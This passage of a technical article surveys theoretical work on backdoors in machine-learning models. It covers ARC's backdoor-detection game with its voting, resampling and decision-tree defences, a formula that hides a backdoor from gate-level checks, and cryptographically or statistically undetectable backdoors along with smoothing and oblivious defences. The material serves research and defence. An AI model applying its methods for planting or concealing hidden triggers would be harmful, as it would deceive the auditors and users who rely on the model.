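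The defender can't detect the flip, because a fair coin chose the trigger's label and both labels are still equally likely after the flip. In either case, the function has 99 random labels that are independent of the input. Unlimited computing time doesn't help, because there is no evidence to analyse. The defender's best strategy is to accept on s, which is always right, and guess on every other input. This wins with probability 0.01 + 0.99/2 = 0.505.

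(In the definition, the attacker chooses one particular f, and here the attacker tosses coins. This makes no difference. A strategy that wins 51 percent of the time against every f would also win 51 percent of the time on average over random ones, and no strategy does.)

The input s matters when ε is smaller. At ε = 0.001, each of the 99 inputs can have a probability of at most 0.001, because flipping the label of a more likely input would be too large a change. The remaining 0.901 goes to s, where the attacker has no valid move, so the defender's limit rises to 0.901 + 0.099/2, or about 95 percent. In general, the attacker has a valid move on a share (d − 1)ε of the inputs, and the defender loses half of those games.

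### How the defender wins by learning and voting

If the defender knew the original function's output on the given input, it could win by comparing that output with the one from the function it has. The two would match if the function was unaltered and differ if the input was a valid trigger. The defender doesn't have the original function, but it does have one that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs, and it can try to learn the original from that.

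The defender can use a result that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. For any class of VC dimension d, there is a method that predicts the label of a new random input from m − 1 random labelled examples, with an error rate of at most d/m.

Threshold rules, which have dimension 1, show where such a bound comes from. Suppose a rule gives a 1 to every number above some unknown threshold, and we have 99 labelled examples. A new number's label is in doubt only if the number falls in the gap between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. If we always predict 0 in the gap, we are wrong only when the new number is the smallest, among all 100, of those whose true label is 1. Each of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of an error is at most 1 in 100, which is d/m.

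The defender's strategy applies the method many times:

1. Ask for m − 1 random inputs, labelled by the function in hand.
2. Use them to predict the label of the given input.
3. Repeat this r times with fresh samples.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual output on the given input. Otherwise accept.

In the indicator example, a typical sample of about a hundred strings contains neither the trigger nor the original special string. Every label in the sample is 0, so the learner predicts 0 for the trigger. But the function outputs 1 on the trigger, so the defender rejects it.

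When the function has a backdoor, a vote can be wrong because the sample is contaminated, meaning it includes an input on which f and f\* disagree. Each example is such an input with probability at most ε, so a sample is contaminated with probability at most (m − 1)ε. A vote can also be wrong because of a learning error, in which every label in the sample is correct but the method still mispredicts the original output on the trigger. This happens with probability at most d/m.

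Larger samples make learning errors rarer but contamination more common. The proof sets m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps each sample's risk of contamination at or below one in five. That would be far too high for a single prediction, but the samples are independent, so with many votes the contaminated share rarely rises far above its average. The chance that a quarter or more of the samples are contaminated is at most exp(−r/200), which the defender can make as small as desired by adding votes.

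Voting protects much less against learning errors. All the votes concern the same input, which may be hard to predict from almost any sample, so most of the votes could be wrong together. The proof therefore doesn't assume that these errors are independent. It uses Markov's inequality, by which the chance that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given threshold is at most its average divided by that threshold. Since the average share of learning errors is at most d/m, the chance that they spoil a quarter or more of the votes is at most 4d/m. If neither problem spoils as much as a quarter of the votes, fewer than half are wrong, and the defender correctly rejects.

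When the function is the original, no sample can be contaminated, so the defender is wrong only if learning errors spoil more than half of the votes. This has probability at most 2d/m. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so the defender loses with probability at most 3d/m plus a term that tends to zero as r grows. Since m is larger than 1/(5ε), 3d/m is less than 15dε.

With d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the numbers come out like this:

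- m is 20,001, so each vote uses 20,000 examples.
- A sample is contaminated with probability at most 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2.
- The average rate of learning errors is at most 100/20,001, or about 0.5 percent.
- The defender wrongly rejects an original function at most 1 percent of the time, and wrongly accepts a backdoored one at most 2 percent of the time, apart from the contamination term.
- With 3,000 votes, the contamination term is below one in a million. The strategy then uses 60 million examples in all and loses at most 1.5 percent of games.

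This argument requires a random trigger. The bound on learning errors is an average over random inputs, so the method could still fail every time on half a percent of them, and an attacker who could choose the trigger would choose one of those. Because the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f, its original label is as easy to predict from f's other labels as the label of any random input.

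The voting method comes from work on a neighbouring problem, in which an adversary corrupts a fraction η of a training set to cause an error on one chosen test input. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, gave a more precise analysis of an existing version of the method. Their learner splits the training set into blocks, trains on each separately and takes a majority vote. One corrupted example can affect only one block, so the adversary has to corrupt many blocks to change the vote. The best achievable error in their setting is proportional to dη, much like the result here, and they list the exact constant as an open problem. A defender in the backdoor game has the advantage that it can draw a fresh sample for every vote.

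The theorem looks discouraging for large neural networks. If the VC dimension is about the number of parameters, a network with a billion parameters gets the 98.5 percent guarantee only if the backdoor changes at most one input in a trillion. ARC points out that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, which learn from far fewer examples than those bounds would require. The defence's accuracy depends on how well the learner actually does, so it too can do better than the theorem guarantees.

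The computing time is a more serious obstacle. The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth builds a graph of all the ways the class can label the sample together with the new input, then searches for a suitable way to direct the graph's edges. A class of VC dimension 100 can allow more than 10²⁷⁰ labellings of 20,001 inputs. For a defender limited to polynomial time, the answer depends on more than the VC dimension.

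### Looking for a more ordinary function nearby

ARC calls the strategy "distillation plus ensembling". Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, and ensembling combines several models, here by a vote. Christiano and colleagues interpret the combination as a form of regularisation, which discourages a learner from choosing odd or overly complicated functions. When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the attacker can flip the trigger's label only by choosing a function that is very "strange" for its class. The defender finds a similar but more normal function and checks whether the two agree on the given input.

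The original function may itself behave strangely on some inputs, perhaps even because of an old backdoor. This rarely causes a false alarm, because the defender checks only one input, and a random input will seldom be one of these.

The strategy uses only the function's outputs, on the given input and on random ones, and ignores the description of the function that the defender receives. It therefore isn't a mechanistic defence. This weakens the inference that Christiano drew in 2022, because a defender who reliably wins this game may be good at relearning functions rather than at telling mechanisms apart.

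Other kinds of regularisation also work. An appendix to the paper, which builds on earlier results by Dmitry Vaintrob, replaces learning and voting with a single random draw. The defender starts with a prior P, a probability distribution over the functions in the class. Write |h − f′| for the probability that functions h and f′ differ on a random input from D. Given a function f′, the defender draws a function h with probability proportional to

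P(h) · exp(−m|h − f′|),

and accepts if h and f′ agree on the given input. Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann distribution, and m plays the part of an inverse temperature. If m is very large, h will nearly always be f′ itself, and the defender will accept everything. If m is close to zero, the draw ignores f′, and h will often disagree with it for no good reason.

We can try this on the 1,024 indicator functions, with a uniform prior. Any two of them differ on 2 inputs, so we set ε = 2/1,024 and m = 1/ε = 512. Each of the 1,023 functions other than f′ then gets exp(−1), or about 0.37, times the weight of f′, so the draw returns f′ only about 0.3 percent of the time. If f′ has a backdoor, it outputs 1 on the trigger and h will almost always output 0, so the defender will reject. If f′ is the original, both functions will almost always output 0 on the random input, so the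 defender will accept.

The general proof requires that the backdoor have only a limited effect on the draw. Since f and f\* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the distances |h − f| and |h − f\*| differ by at most ε for every h. Replacing f with f\* can therefore raise the weight of h by a factor of at most exp(mε). The defender divides by the total weight to get probabilities, and that total can shrink by at most the same factor. So no function becomes more than exp(2mε) times as likely, or about 7.4 times when m = 1/ε. If a draw centred on f would rarely be wrong about f's output on the trigger, a draw centred on f\* will rarely be wrong about it either.

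The draw also has to be accurate, meaning that a function drawn around f usually agrees with f on a random input. With a suitable prior, the average disagreement is at most a constant times (d/m) log(m/d). One such prior takes m random inputs, picks one of the labellings that the class allows on them, each with equal probability, and then takes any function in the class with that labelling. Setting m = 1/ε and combining the two requirements gives a chance of losing of at most a constant times

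dε · log(1/(dε)).

The voting strategy achieves the same bound without the logarithm. For d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the logarithm is about 7, although the constants also differ. The extra factor arises because the Boltzmann draw doesn't fully use the available information about f. It is similar to learning from m examples that contain a steady amount of noise. Christiano and colleagues also construct classes for which no prior removes the logarithm from the accuracy bound, so a better result would need a different kind of argument. As with voting, the defence works only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

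A closely related method works in a harder version of the poisoning problem, where no function in the class fits the data perfectly. The method, from *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025), draws a hypothesis at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with its error on the training data. The resulting error exceeds that of the best function in the class by about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better in general.

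Despite the weaker bound, the backdoor game paper describes resampling as more promising than voting for real models. Resampling takes one draw instead of many rounds of learning, and an approximate version could start from the existing network, for example by adding random noise to its parameters, instead of training a new one from scratch. The defender can also check how accurate the draw is for the given function, without relying on a worst-case bound for the whole class. The paper also expresses the hope that such approximations will be more mechanistic, and that they might even catch backdoors that were already in the original function. The theorem covers neither hope, since a defender in this game is supposed to accept the original function whatever it contains.

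## Decision trees: a fast defence that reads how the output was computed

The voting defence wins the backdoor game, but it searches through all the ways a function class can label a large sample, which takes far too long. Christiano and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. A class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), a detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Here n is the input length in bits, ε limits the attacker's changes and δ limits the defender's losses.

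The definition has to limit ε because even unlimited computing time doesn't help the defender once ε is large compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension.

An inverse-polynomial ε is small enough for a defender with unlimited time. The definition assumes that every function in the class has a description of polynomial length, say R bits. The class therefore has at most 2^R functions, so it can't label more than R inputs in every possible way, and its VC dimension is at most R. The voting defence loses with probability at most 15 times the VC dimension times ε, so it meets the target once ε is below δ/(15R). A class can therefore fail the stricter standard only because the defender's computation takes too long.

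### Defending by learning

If a class has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use that algorithm in place of the slow prediction method and keep the rest of the voting defence the same. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

Suppose the defender is allowed to lose at most 1 percent of games, so δ = 0.01. For each vote, it runs the learner with the error tolerance and the failure probability both set to δ/12, or about 0.0008. The resulting hypothesis mislabels a random input with probability at most δ/6. The proof uses just over 200 · log(1/δ) votes, or 922 in this case. Learning errors then account for losses in at most 0.5 percent of games, and contaminated samples account for less than another 0.5 percent.

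Each sample's risk of contamination must be at most one in five, so the more examples the learner needs, the smaller ε must be. For the interval rules, the two-strip argument gives about 18,700 examples per vote, so ε can be at most about 1 in 93,000. An efficient learner needs only polynomially many examples, so an inverse polynomial ε is always small enough.

Kaneko's theorem on backdoors planted by poisoning labels has a similar scope. It covers efficiently learnable classes, and its key assumption fails for classes that can represent one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

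### Classes that are easy to defend and hard to learn

The converse is less obvious. A PAC learner sees only labelled examples and must produce a hypothesis that is good nearly everywhere, while the defender has the function's full description and must judge a single input. In *backdoors and deceptive alignment*, awestover's reading notes on the paper attribute any gap between defending and learning to these differences.

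Christiano and colleagues first prove a gap in a setting with a random oracle, an idealised source of randomness that every program can consult. A program can send the oracle any string and get back a bit. A fair coin flip fixes the bit for each string in advance, so the same string always gets the same bit. The function class has one function for each n-bit key. To evaluate the function with key K on an input x, a program joins K and x into one string and sends it to the oracle.

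With n = 20, there are about a million functions and a million inputs. Any two functions are independent lists of a million coin tosses, so they disagree on about half of the inputs. There are more than 500 billion pairs of functions, but the chance that even one pair disagrees on fewer than 49 percent of inputs is negligible. So if inputs are drawn uniformly and ε is small, the attacker has no valid backdoored function to switch to, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

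The attacker may also choose a different distribution over inputs. Concentrating the probability on a few inputs doesn't help, because changing the output on any of them would exceed ε. The proof shows that spreading the probability over many inputs doesn't help either, provided ε is small enough.

Learning this class is computationally infeasible. Without the key, the labels a learner has seen provide no information about the others, and finding the key by trial and error can take up to 2ⁿ guesses. The theorem shows that no learner can learn the class in 1.5ⁿ steps or fewer, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ for n = 100.

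A fixed table of random bits could replace the oracle, so the gap also exists in ordinary computation. But the table would need an entry for every pair of key and input, which is 2²⁰⁰ entries for n = 100, and no one could evaluate such functions in polynomial time.

The paper calls this example unsatisfying, because the defender wins only when the attacker can't make a legal move. A small change to the class fixes that. Each function now consists of one of the random functions, one special input, and the output to give on that input. When the trigger arrives, the attacker can keep the random function, make the trigger the special input, and assign it the opposite output. The new function differs from the old one only on the trigger and perhaps on the old special input, so on at most 2 of the 2ⁿ inputs.

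The attacker now always has a valid move when inputs are uniform, but the defender still wins. The defender reads the special input from the function's description and rejects if it matches the input it was given. This almost never happens with a random input to the original function, but almost always happens with a valid trigger for the backdoored function, because switching to a different random function would change about half of the outputs. The class is still as hard to learn as before.

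This shows that a defence can beat every learning algorithm even when real backdoors exist. But the class is contrived, because each description has a labelled slot for what the defender is looking for.

It also still depends on the oracle or the enormous table. The paper's Conjecture 5.4 is that, if one-way functions exist, some class of polynomial-time computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The obvious candidate is a pseudorandom function, which can be built from any one-way function. It uses a short key, without which no polynomial-time algorithm can tell its outputs from random bits.

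The difficulty is that two keys may give almost the same function. Suppose we take a pseudorandom function and use part of the key to specify one input whose output is flipped. The outputs still look random, because nobody without the key is likely to find that input. But each function now has many nearly identical versions, and an attacker can switch between them. Christiano and colleagues thought that adapting the proof might not be too hard, and awestover suggests looking for pseudorandom functions with a guaranteed minimum distance between keys.

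### Counting the questions in a decision tree

Decision trees are a more familiar class, and the defence for them is simpler than any of these. At each branching point, a decision tree checks a particular bit of the input and goes left for 0 or right for 1, until it reaches a leaf that contains the output. The size of a tree is its number of leaves. The depth of a leaf here is the number of different bits the tree checks on the way to it.

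The defence applies when inputs are uniform, so that every bit is an independent fair coin toss. The defender runs the tree on the given input, counts the bits it checks, and rejects if there are too many. For trees with at most s leaves, it rejects when

2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s.

With 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1 in 100,000. Since 2¹⁶ (65,536) is below 100,000 and 2¹⁷ (131,072) is above it, the defender accepts at depth 16 and rejects at depth 17 or more. The proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is 10⁻¹⁰ here.

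If the tree is the original, a false alarm is unlikely because a random input rarely gets that deep. A leaf at depth k receives a random input with probability 2^(−k), as all k bits have to come out right. Each leaf at depth 17 or more therefore receives at most one input in 131,072. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, they would together receive less than 1 percent of inputs. (They can't all be, since every input has to end up somewhere.)

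Let f be the original tree, f\* the backdoored one and x\* the trigger. If the backdoor is valid, x\* must follow a long path in at least one of the two trees. On every input that reaches the same leaf as x\* in both trees, f gives the same output as it does on x\*, and f\* gives the opposite output. The trees therefore disagree on all of these inputs, and a valid backdoor lets them disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.

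An input is sure to belong to this set if it matches x\* on every bit that either tree checks along the way. The number of such bits is at most the sum of the two depths, and is smaller if the trees check some of the same bits. A random input matches all of them with probability at least 2 to the power of minus that sum, so

2^(−depth in f − depth in f\*) ≤ ε.

For ε below 10⁻¹⁰, the two depths must add up to at least 34, because 2⁻³³ is slightly more than 10⁻¹⁰. The trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f, so with probability above 99 percent its depth in f is at most 16. Its depth in f\* is then at least 18, so the defender rejects. The defender loses less than 1 percent of the time in either case.

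The attacker does have valid moves. Suppose the original tree has 900 leaves and the trigger lands on one at depth 10. The attacker can replace that leaf with a chain of 24 checks, each comparing a new bit with the trigger's. The new tree gives the opposite output if every bit matches and the old output otherwise. This adds only 24 leaves and changes the output on about 6 in 100 billion inputs. But the trigger now sits at depth 34, where the defender will notice it. A cleverer attacker could rebuild the tree from scratch, but the inequality holds for every pair of trees, so the trigger would still be at depth 18 or more.

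The inequality is symmetric in the two trees, so it doesn't determine which one has the long path. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an input with a very long path in the original tree and give it a short path in the new one. The defender would then accept the backdoored tree, which is why the random draw matters here too.

The proof also requires a uniform distribution, or at least one in which the bits are independent. Suppose that the second bit is nearly always a copy of the first. A tree that outputs the first bit and a tree that outputs the second will then almost always agree, yet each has depth 1, so the inequality fails. The paper suggests that similar defences probably exist for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even without assuming independence.

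### How this compares with learning the tree

The defender needs no labelled examples and takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas the voting defence would have to learn hundreds of new trees.

As far as Christiano and colleagues knew in 2024, it was an open question whether polynomial-size decision trees are efficiently learnable from uniform random examples. They are efficiently learnable if the learner may also ask for the output on inputs it chooses. A defender can answer these requests itself by running the tree, so decision trees are already efficiently defendable by learning and voting, at least for uniform inputs. The depth check is faster because those learning algorithms generally need a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to n.

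The depth check uses the path that produced this particular output, and never runs the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the structure of the function in this way. The Alignment Research Center said that whether such defences exist was the open question about its game that it most wanted others to study.

The path an input takes through a decision tree fully explains the tree's output. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, and under uniform inputs a leaf's depth determines how often it is reached. The leaves therefore provide what the guarded-diamond algorithm needed, a list of disjoint reasons, each covering a known share of inputs. Both methods flag an output when its reason is rare enough, so both can raise false alarms when a rare reason is innocent, as with the few deep leaves an original tree may have.

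### A backdoor that no single gate reveals

One might hope to extend this defence to Boolean formulas, which combine input bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate if at least one is. The defence would run the formula on the given input, record the bits each gate receives, and reject the input if some gate receives a combination that random inputs hardly ever produce. This matches an intuition in awestover's notes that inserting a backdoor essentially means adding an "if" statement that recognises the trigger, and that a defender who has both the function and the trigger should be able to spot that statement.

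Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this defence. With four input bits, the original function is

f = x₄ AND x₃,

and the backdoored one is

f\* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

The two functions agree on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. On the remaining input, 1110, f outputs 0 and f\* outputs 1. The table traces this trigger through the six gates of f\*, from the inside out.

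| Gate | Pattern on the trigger | Share of random inputs that give this pattern | Share for the gate's rarest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| B = x₁ OR A | 1, 0 | 6/16 | 2/16 |
| C = B AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 6/16 | 2/16 |
| D = x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| E = C OR D | 1, 0 | 4/16 | 2/16 |
| Output = E AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5/16 | 3/16 |

When the input is the trigger, every gate receives a pattern that at least a quarter of all inputs produce. Across all inputs, no gate receives a pattern that fewer than one in eight inputs produce.

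Read's construction works for any number of bits, and the one-in-eight bound stays the same as the trigger becomes rarer. With four bits, the trigger is one input in 16. With 40 bits, the formula has 114 gates and differs from the original on a single input out of about a trillion, but a defender who checks the gates one at a time still sees nothing unusual.

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, shows what is going on. The four-bit formula becomes

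f\* = (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃).

The first part is the backdoor, and the second is the original function. The first part equals 1 on the trigger and, with probability 1/8, on a random input. In the 40-bit version, the corresponding part checks 39 bits at once and equals 1 on only about one input in 550 billion, so a defender looking at this version would notice it immediately.

Both versions compute the same function, so whether the backdoor is visible depends on how the formula is written. In a decision tree, all the conditions for an output lie along one path, where the defender can count them. Read's formula also checks a long list of conditions, but it mixes each check with parts of the original function, so no single gate represents the rare combination.

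The paper suggests a defence that first rewrites the formula and then looks for unlikely patterns. Multiplying out every formula isn't practical, because a product of 50 two-term brackets becomes a sum of 2⁵⁰ terms, over a quadrillion. The defender would need to know which rewriting exposes a backdoor without making the formula too long to handle.

### Shallow circuits

Decision trees can be defended faster than they can be learned, and the random functions can be defended even though they can't be learned. No one has yet found a class with this second property that people would study for other reasons. Christiano and colleagues consider finding one a central challenge.

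Their candidate is the class of shallow Boolean circuits. A circuit is like a formula except that it can use the output of one gate in several places. "Shallow" means that the longest chain of gates grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, the number of input bits, so squaring n doubles the permitted length. Polynomial-size circuits of this kind compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, so Read's example is a reason for caution about this class too.

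Kearns and Valiant showed in 1994 that shallow circuits are not efficiently PAC learnable if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Computing a discrete cube root means recovering a number from the remainder left when its cube is divided by a large number whose prime factors are secret. Polynomial-size circuits with no limit on depth are not efficiently defendable under standard cryptographic assumptions, because an attacker can obfuscate them. The paper's Question 7.1 is whether shallow circuits are efficiently defendable under reasonable cryptographic assumptions.

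As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an answer to this question or a proof of Conjecture 5.4. In the reading notes, awestover starts with single-gate circuits. Suppose ε is one in a million and the original function is an AND of several input bits. If it combines fewer than 19 bits, every other AND differs from it on too many inputs to be a valid backdoor. If it combines 19 or more, it outputs 0 on nearly every input, including the trigger, so a backdoored AND has to output 1 on the trigger. The defender can reject whenever a gate with that many inputs gives its rare output. awestover proposes constant-depth circuits as the next case but doesn't solve it.

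A related result concerns a defender who sees only labelled examples. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) adds a small trigger to a circuit, which checks t input bits against a chosen pattern and changes the output if they all match. The trigger needs at most 2t + 2 extra gates. For t = 40, that is at most 82 gates, and a circuit already at least eight gates deep becomes only one gate deeper. With enough extra gates to check a number of bits proportional to n, certifying a shallow circuit from examples alone can require exponentially many examples. The defender in the backdoor game also has the circuit and an input that may be the trigger. It remains open whether a polynomial-time strategy can use them well enough to tell whether the input is the trigger.

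## Boolean circuits: backdoors that cryptography hides

If two widely used cryptographic assumptions hold, and circuits can have any depth, a polynomial-time defender who has both the circuit and the input can do only negligibly better than guess whether the input triggers a backdoor. Cryptographers had already reached a similar conclusion about detection at rest, where an auditor has a model but no suspicious input. Under that earlier result, a defender at runtime still had some good options.

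### Auditing a model without a suspicious input

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. This model has a trigger close to every input, whereas the attacker in the backdoor game needs only one.

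The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one. For every such test, the difference between how often it raises an alarm on the two kinds of model must be negligible, meaning that as the security parameter n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and the inverse of every other polynomial in n.

How much the company can hide depends on what the auditor is allowed to inspect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that an auditor can't detect by querying the model. Without the key, even someone who reads the whole backdoored model can't find an input on which it differs from the original, and seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help them produce new ones. But they might still notice that the model contains a backdoor, because the theorem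 guarantees that its presence is hidden only from auditors limited to queries.

The theorem for auditors who can read all the weights covers a narrower class of models, those trained with Random Fourier Features. This algorithm gives a network one hidden layer with random weights and learns only how to combine that layer's outputs. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case, the company can plant a backdoor that no polynomial-time test can detect, even with the complete network and the training data. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A similar theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, and relies on a different hardness assumption.

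Existing detectors that look for the statistical traces a backdoor leaves in a network can't find cryptographically hidden backdoors unless they also solve the underlying hard problem. These backdoors also make it hard to certify that a classifier is robust to small changes in its input. If a perfectly robust training algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, someone can produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a small change to any input can activate the backdoor.

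Goldwasser and colleagues show that the bank can't always remove a backdoor by training the model further. Anyone can convert a network into one that computes the same function, has one more layer, and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors that stay undetected even when someone reads all the weights can also survive further training.

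### When the weights contain nothing to find

An auditor with unlimited computing time could break the cryptography behind the 2022 theorems. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that even this auditor could not detect, in a class of networks that can have any number of layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the network's inputs must be integers from a bounded range.

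Their backdoor has the opposite effect to the bank's. It lets its owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. In one of their images, an altered picture of an ankle boot looks different from the original, but the network places the two closer together than two ordinary pictures of boots. Someone could use such pairs to create false matches, or to keep a system from reacting to an input when it should.

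The theorem bounds the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage that any test can have in telling them apart. It is at most about √(m/n), leaving out logarithmic factors. The theorem also measures the backdoor's strength. This compares the closest pair of outputs that an efficient outsider can find with what the owner can guarantee for every input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the strength is at least about

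2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. Apart from the factors left out, a test gains an advantage of at most 0.1, while the owner can produce outputs about 10²⁷/β times closer together than an outsider can.

An advantage of 0.1 is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so this guarantee allows auditors a larger advantage than the 2022 theorems do, but it holds even if they have unlimited computing time. The new backdoor also gives its owner a real benefit over people without the key, which the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 doesn't. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key to the 2022 backdoor can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the ones that backdoor provides.

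The honest networks in this class also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. An exhaustive search would find these pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. A backdoored network differs mostly in that its trainer knows how to produce such pairs, so asking whether the weights contain a backdoor may not be useful here.

### What changes when the input arrives

The auditor in these theorems has no triggered input. Having one can make a big difference, as the backdoor that works for every training procedure shows. Its security comes from digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. An auditor can't forge a signature, so they can't find a trigger. But a defender who has the model's description and a triggered input can run the public check and see the input pass. To fool this defender, an attacker would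 also have to hide the check.

Defenders can also try to make a backdoor harmless without recognising it. The 2022 paper analyses smoothing, which replaces the model's output on an input with the average of its outputs on randomly perturbed copies of that input. It proves that the smoothed model gives nearly the same output on any two inputs less than a chosen distance σ apart. The smoothed model is about as accurate as the original, with some added error that grows with σ, and each answer takes only a constant number of queries. The theorem covers any model whose outputs are numbers in a bounded range, even one designed maliciously, but it requires the correct answers and the distribution of inputs to be smooth, so that similar inputs have similar correct answers.

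For classifiers with two labels, the defender can take a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Vafa (2026), *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, cites a guarantee for this vote that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If 90 percent of the noisy copies get the label "dog", the vote stays "dog" for every input within 1.28σ of the original, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0 the vote returns the classifier's own label, and with a very large σ the noise obscures the input.

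Smoothing protects only against changes that are small compared with σ. An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and raising σ may ruin the model's accuracy. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around a target input, so that the noisy copies are wrong too. This hardly affects average accuracy, because a small region fills very little of a high-dimensional space. In 100 dimensions, for example, a ball with a tenth of another ball's radius has only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its volume.

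### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this weakness by querying the model far from the target. They compare their defense to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The analogy comes from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper.

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. In Vafa's version, you want to add 595 and 1431 on a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes, and you worry that it will get this particular sum wrong. You pick a random number r, compute 595 + r and 1431 − r, and add the results. With r = 300, this gives 895 + 1131 = 2026. The arithmetic wraps around at some fixed number, so each shifted number is equally likely to be any value in the range. If the calculator is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs,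 the chance of an error in any of the three steps is at most 45 percent. The correct answer therefore comes up more than half the time, so you can find it by repeating the procedure with new values of r and taking the most common result.

A backdoored model is also accurate on average and wrong on inputs the attacker chose. If the defender can work out the correct answer to one input from the model's answers to random inputs, the attacker's choice of target no longer matters. This requires a known relationship between the correct answers to different inputs, and the 2024 paper proves results for three types.

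| Correct answers are close to | What the defender produces | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree | A complete clean model | Needs uniform inputs and some correctly labelled examples |
| A linear function of n variables | A clean answer for one input | Errors grow by a factor proportional to n |
| A polynomial of degree d in n variables | A clean answer for one input | Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d |

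As a one-dimensional example of the linear case, suppose the correct output is 2x + 1, but the attacker has made the model output 100 at x = 5. The defender queries the model at x = 2 and x = 3, gets 5 and 7, and extends the line through these two points to x = 5, which gives 11. With n variables, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the target, extrapolates in the same way, repeats this several times and takes the median. Random points tend to be far from the target in high dimensions, so extrapolation magnifies small errors in the model's outputs. Guaranteeing an error of at most δ therefore requires a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

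The polynomial case becomes expensive quickly. For 100 variables and degree 3, (nd²)^d is 900³, or 729 million.

The Fourier-heavy case uses the fact that every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain input bits are 1. In a Fourier-heavy function, every weight is either zero or above some threshold. A model that is close to such a function must give substantial weight to the same parities. The defender extracts these parities from the model and re-estimates their weights from correctly labelled examples, so the resulting function doesn't depend on how the attacker designed the model.

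Goldwasser and colleagues call a defense secure if its output is essentially what it would have been had it come from a clean source that the defender chose without looking at the suspect model. The defender doesn't have to recover exactly what some original model would have answered, as it does in the backdoor game. The attacker can pick the target input, which is random in the game, but can't control the correct answers or the distribution of inputs.

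These defences work because the correct answers have a structure that the defender knows. Christiano and colleagues base their impossibility result on a function with no structure that an efficient defender could use.

### Three tools for hiding one changed answer

The result, Theorem 5.5 in their paper, concerns Boolean circuits of polynomial size. The Alignment Research Center says such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. If each gate in a circuit takes a bounded number of inputs, a neural network of the same depth can compute the same function.

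The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to invert, and they are enough to build pseudorandom functions.

The proof needs a pseudorandom function that is also puncturable. The owner of the key K can choose an input x\* and make a punctured key, which gives the right output on every input except x\*. To a polynomial-time observer with the punctured key, the output on x\* still looks like a fair coin toss. One-way functions are enough to build a puncturable function too.

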